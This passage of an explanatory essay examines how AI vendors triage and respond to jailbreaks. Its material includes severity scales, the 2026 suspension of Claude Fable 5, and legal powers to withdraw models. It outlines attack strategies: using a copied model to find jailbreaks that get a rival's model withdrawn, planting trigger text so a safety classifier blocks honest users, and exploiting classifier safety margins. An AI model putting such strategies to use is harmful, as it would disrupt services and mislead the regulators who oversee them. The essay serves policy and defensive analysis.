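### A scale for deciding how fast to act

A vendor that receives many reports has to decide which to handle first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the scores to get a provisional level:

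- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily he could obtain the technique.

If a jailbreak adds no capability, it gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if the vendor has no quick repair or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another, but they can't lower it. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to devastate a power grid, it promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around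 the clock.

The scale suits a flaw that an honest researcher reports better than one found in secret, mainly because of how it scores discoverability. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability, but someone with a copy of the model can do that work without the vendor knowing. A low score makes sense when only a trusted researcher knows about the flaw, since criminals probably don't have it yet. If the vendor learns of the same flaw from an attack, at least one criminal already has it, so the difficulty of finding it no longer makes it less urgent. Assessors could correct for this by raising the level, but the draft's examples of reasons to do so don't include discovery through an attack.

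A copy can also change a jailbreak's score for capability gain. Anthropic measures this gain against tools people can already get, so a jailbreak that is severe one year can be trivial a few years later. If someone publishes a clone with the original's hacking skills and no safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same skills in the original adds little and could fall to CJS-0. That ranking would be sensible, but the score would be low because of the harm people can already do with the clone.

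The Frontier Model Forum published a similar scale in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that this scale also rates four points, each from 0 to 3, and that the Forum advises against relying on it yet. A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes very expensive computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. A well-funded attacker with stolen weights may have all three. The Forum says a 0 doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and vendors should handle it through their usual policies and security practices.

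Both scales can shorten the time between a report and a repair, but neither helps a vendor learn of a flaw sooner, since it can't rate a jailbreak it hasn't seen. If the fraudster finds a flaw on day 10 and the company learns of it on day 100, cutting the repair from 14 days to one reduces the time he can exploit it from 104 days to 91.

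## Whether a vendor could shut down its service

The invoice company can stop the fraud before it repairs the flaw by shutting down its service. In the earlier example, it learned of the flaw on day 100 and finished the repair on day 114. Shutting down on day 100 would have prevented the last 14 days of fraud, but every honest customer would also have lost the service for those 14 days.

Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends largely on how much the vendor knows about the flaw. To use invented figures, suppose customers send the vendor 10,000 invoices a day, and the forgeries that pass cost them $5,000 a day. If the vendor closed the service, customers would have to check every invoice by hand, which at $3 each would cost $30,000 a day, six times the loss from fraud. But if the vendor knows that the forgeries all have handwritten totals, and 500 invoices a day have them, it can pay people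 to check only those, for $1,500. A vendor that understands a flaw can usually find a cheaper response than a shutdown. A shutdown makes more sense when the vendor doesn't know what is wrong, or when even one more successful attack would be a disaster.

### From one account to the whole service

A vendor can stop as little as one account or as much as everything it sells.

| Measure | What the vendor needs | What it stops | Who else it harms |
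|---|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | A way to tell which accounts the attacker uses | His requests, until he gets another account | Honest users it bans by mistake, and owners of stolen accounts |
| Closing a region or cutting off one customer | Knowledge of where users are, or of who is behind an account | Requests that come openly from that region or customer | Everyone else in the region, or the customer's own users |
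| Withdrawing one model | Another model to offer, if it wants to stay in business | Every request to that model through the vendor | Everyone whose work depends on the model |
| Stopping the whole service | The money to survive without sales | All use through the vendor | All customers, and the people they serve |

A vendor loses little by banning an attacker, but it has to identify the attacker first, and losing one account barely affects someone who has a supply of them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. It acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has real downsides with customers.

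Cutting off one customer is easy if the vendor chose its customers individually. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, it had given an earlier Mythos model only to organisations on an approved list. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic to remove a telecommunications company from the list, and that a source close to Anthropic said it did so quickly. Cutting off a whole region is harder. Anthropic tried to keep its most advanced models away from foreign adversaries, but the companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly gained access through intermediaries.

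Once a vendor withdraws a model, attackers can no longer evade it on the vendor's own service. The flaw may remain in the vendor's other products, because two products can run on the same weights or closely related ones. A company with only one model, like the invoice company, would have to stop its service to withdraw the model. If a large vendor stopped all its services, it would interrupt many businesses that had never used the flawed model.

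### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's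 Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that applied export controls to both.

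The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. It had done so by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, while its other models kept running.

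Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 itself, not a clone, and Anthropic withdrew the model because a government order left the company no practical alternative. The case is good evidence that a large vendor can take its best model offline within hours, but much weaker evidence that a vendor would choose to, since Anthropic kept the model running for as long as it legally could.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier described earlier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, though customers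 who reached it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited longer.

### Anthropic's objection and the government's reasons

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the response. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could also write the demonstration code. Anthropic wrote that withdrawing models for flaws like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

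Officials described a more serious flaw. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that were true, the same method might have unlocked far more than the few examples in Amazon's report, so it wouldn't matter that weaker models could reproduce those examples.

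The available evidence mostly favours Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders check its claim.

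Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed it and didn't need to.

The officials complained about Anthropic's behavior as much as about the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the flaw or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

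Outsiders can't tell which account of those conversations is right, but in both, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and it did so only after they ordered it to. A vendor that thinks a flaw is minor and has just launched its most important product will probably want to keep the product running while it investigates. Anthropic also had more to lose than most vendors would, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

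### DeepSeek, Tay and Cursor

DeepSeek restricted its service for a different reason. In late January 2025, when people around the world were rushing to try its chatbot, the company said it was under large-scale malicious attack and limited new registrations. For a time, people without a Chinese phone number could have trouble signing up, while existing users could still log in. This protected the service for existing users but turned away new customers when demand was highest. A limit like this helps against an attacker who floods a service with traffic or needs many new accounts, but not against one who already has an account and needs only a few requests.

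Microsoft went further with Tay, an experimental chatbot it launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay picked up language from the people who wrote to it, and within a day users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. This decision was easier than the one Anthropic faced ten years later, because Tay was a free experiment that nobody's work depended on, and keeping it online would have done Microsoft more harm.

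OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a programming tool, concerned a single large customer. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to the tool on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and noted Musk's admission under oath that his company xAI had broken them. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

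OpenAI never carried out the plan. When the deadline came, it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement expands access to OpenAI's Astra models and adds protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published the details, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

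The protections on outputs matter most for copying, because a company that controls a popular tool may see many questions and answers that it could use to train a model. But Constantin notes that even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying the standard price. Ending OpenAI's contract with Cursor would therefore not have cut off the people who used it.

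Seventy-six days is too long to wait when an attack is already under way. A vendor that owes a customer months of notice before a commercial cutoff needs a separate right to suspend access immediately in an emergency.

### What a shutdown leaves running

Shutting down a vendor's service doesn't affect stolen weights or a finished clone, because both run on the attacker's own computers. So if the danger is what people can do with a capable model, a shutdown prevents only the harm they couldn't do by other means. For example, if an attacker could do $10 million of damage with the original and $7 million with his clone, a shutdown would prevent at most $3 million of damage. If he has stolen the weights, it may prevent none, since his copy can do whatever the original could and runs without a classifier.

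Shutting down the service would, however, stop attacks on the vendor's own users. The fraudster's forgeries earn money only if the invoice company's service accepts them. Once the service is closed, nobody will pay, even if his copy still approves them. Similarly, someone who has used a copy to find out how to make a company's customer-service chatbot reveal private data still needs the chatbot to be running, because the copy doesn't hold the data.

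A shutdown can also interrupt copying. A company that distils a model needs a steady supply of answers, especially from new models. MiniMax couldn't have switched to a new Claude model if Anthropic had withdrawn it. Some of the accused companies' products allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude in secret, and such products would stop working if Anthropic stopped answering. But if a copier already has most of what it wanted, the vendor would be giving up its sales to protect only the rest.

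Shutting down a model that protects people can help the attacker. If an email filter stops, the mail system can either deliver everything unchecked (failing open) or hold everything back (failing closed), which cuts the company off from its mail. Suppose an attacker knows a trick that gets 100 malicious emails a day past a filter that catches 5,000 others. If the filter were turned off and everything delivered, those 100 would still arrive, along with the other 5,000. A filter vendor therefore has to keep a flawed model running, or replace it with something else, far more often than a chatbot vendor does.

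A vendor may not be able to switch its model off. For example, anyone who had kept an old version of Cylance's antivirus model could still run it after the company sent out its update.

### Shutdown as an attacker's aim

A rival can profit from a shutdown without misusing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks after a report about one narrow jailbreak, while its competitors kept selling theirs. Herrera and Nolan call the export controls an existential threat to the company.

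There is no public evidence that Amazon or the other callers wanted this result. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. But someone who did want a competitor's model withdrawn now has an example of how it might happen.

A clone would make this easier, because the rival could search it in private for a jailbreak that also worked on the live service, then give that jailbreak to officials or journalists. He wouldn't have to break into anything, and it would be hard to tell him from an honest researcher. The earlier objection, that a rival would expose a flaw his own product may share, is also weaker here. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos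 had set. A company with a slightly weaker model could therefore have reported a flaw that both models had and seen the government act only against the stronger one.

How much the rival can achieve depends on how officials judge such reports. If they act on any jailbreak that works, he needs only one, and Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If they consider what the jailbreak adds to what people can already do, he needs a serious one, which is much harder to find. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the suspension would push officials towards the second approach.

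An attacker can also try to make the safeguards block honest users. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found that hiding about 30 characters of harmless-looking text in users' requests made Llama Guard 3, a screening model from Meta, block more than 97% of those requests. The service would have seemed broken to users, although the model behind the filter was working normally.

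The attacker has to get his text into other people's requests, for example by tampering with their software, so he can't disrupt a whole service just by opening an account. The researchers could work out what would trigger Llama Guard 3 because Meta has published its weights. If a vendor kept its classifier secret, an attacker would need a copy of it, or a similar model whose false alarms carried over to the vendor's. A copied screening model could thus help someone block other people's legitimate requests, even if he had no interest in getting forbidden ones past the original.

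He could also get a similar effect by reporting real jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it can widen that margin to be surer of catching harmful ones. Suppose a vendor handles 10 million coding requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 50,000. If it responds to a new jailbreak by making the classifier stricter, and the rate rises to 0.8%, honest customers have another 30,000 requests blocked every day until it refines the classifier again. (These figures are also invented.) One person with a supply of minor jailbreaks could keep a vendor repeating this cycle for months.

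The damage from false alarms depends on what the service does with a blocked request. Fable 5's service passes it to Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If a service returns only an error message, false alarms amount to a partial shutdown.

Even account bans can help an attacker. If a criminal steals a company's API key and sends forbidden requests with it, the vendor will probably block the key, and the company's software will stop working. The vendor can limit this harm by contacting the owner and issuing a new key quickly, but it first has to work out that the owner wasn't responsible.

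### Who can order a model withdrawn

The United States used export law against Fable 5, in a way that lawyers dispute. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals.

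The legal dispute is over whether someone who gets an answer from a model has received an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

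Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue that giving foreign users access to a model might amount to giving them the model, because they can train a copy on its answers, which is called distillation. The essay doubts that this would succeed, because the rules treat a similar case differently. They don't count sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, with a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. If that possibility doesn't make object code controlled technology, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers controlled technology either.

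Access to the weights themselves would probably count as a release, so the law is clearest about copying the weights, which is also the kind of copying a shutdown can do least about. An order can forbid an American company to hand over its weights, but it can't recover weights that have been stolen.

A company sued over the order on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the controls but kept the option of bringing them back. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the Commerce Secretary reserved the right, in a letter of 30 June, to reconsider if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, which include detecting security risks and reporting malicious activity to the government. The letter sets no criteria for that decision and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools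 at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission such a power. The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As passed in 2024, the Act let the Commission enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

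This process is more predictable than a phone call with a 90-minute deadline, but it is likely slower, and an attack could be over before a dialogue began. It also has the same practical limit. The Commission can have a provider withdraw a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, the provider can only stop offering them and can't delete the copies.

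### What contracts allow, and how customers keep working

Vendors usually reserve a right to suspend customers. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users let it suspend an account if the user breaks its rules, if the law requires it, or if the use could harm anyone. Such clauses give a vendor broad grounds to act against an attacker. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, as Cursor did, and may get months of notice before a vendor can end the contract.

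The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but don't protect them if the provider stops serving them.

Spencer Fane, a law firm, found that many contracts did not cover the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. Vendors typically compensate customers for short technical failures, and customers can sometimes end a contract after a long one, but few contracts cover a government taking a model offline for two or three weeks. The firm recommends clauses that give customers more as the interruption gets longer, starting with prompt notice and lower fees, then help moving to another model, and finally the right to end the contract. It also advises customers to ask whether a vendor knows of any pending government action against its models.

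Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, looked at why the order had cut off Americans as well. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that developers and their customers need to consider whether to have controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept the models running for US citizens. But every user would have to prove their identity before using a chatbot, and honest foreign customers would still lose access.

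Even with a contract, a business needs a substitute it has already tested to keep running on the day its model disappears, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. Programming tools such as Grok Build make switching easier by letting users choose among models from several companies. But a company that has written its software around one model may need weeks to adapt it. Some businesses can go back to doing the work by hand for a while, as the invoice company's customers could, if they still employ people who know how.

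If a vendor shuts down its service because of an attack, the customer also has to consider which flaws the substitute shares with the original. Another model from the same vendor is usually the easiest replacement, but it may have the same blind spot. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a vendor's own smaller model gave the same answers as the original far more often than another company's model did. A model from a different company is more likely to stop an attack fitted closely to the original, but it will have other flaws, and attacks that work on most models will work on it too.
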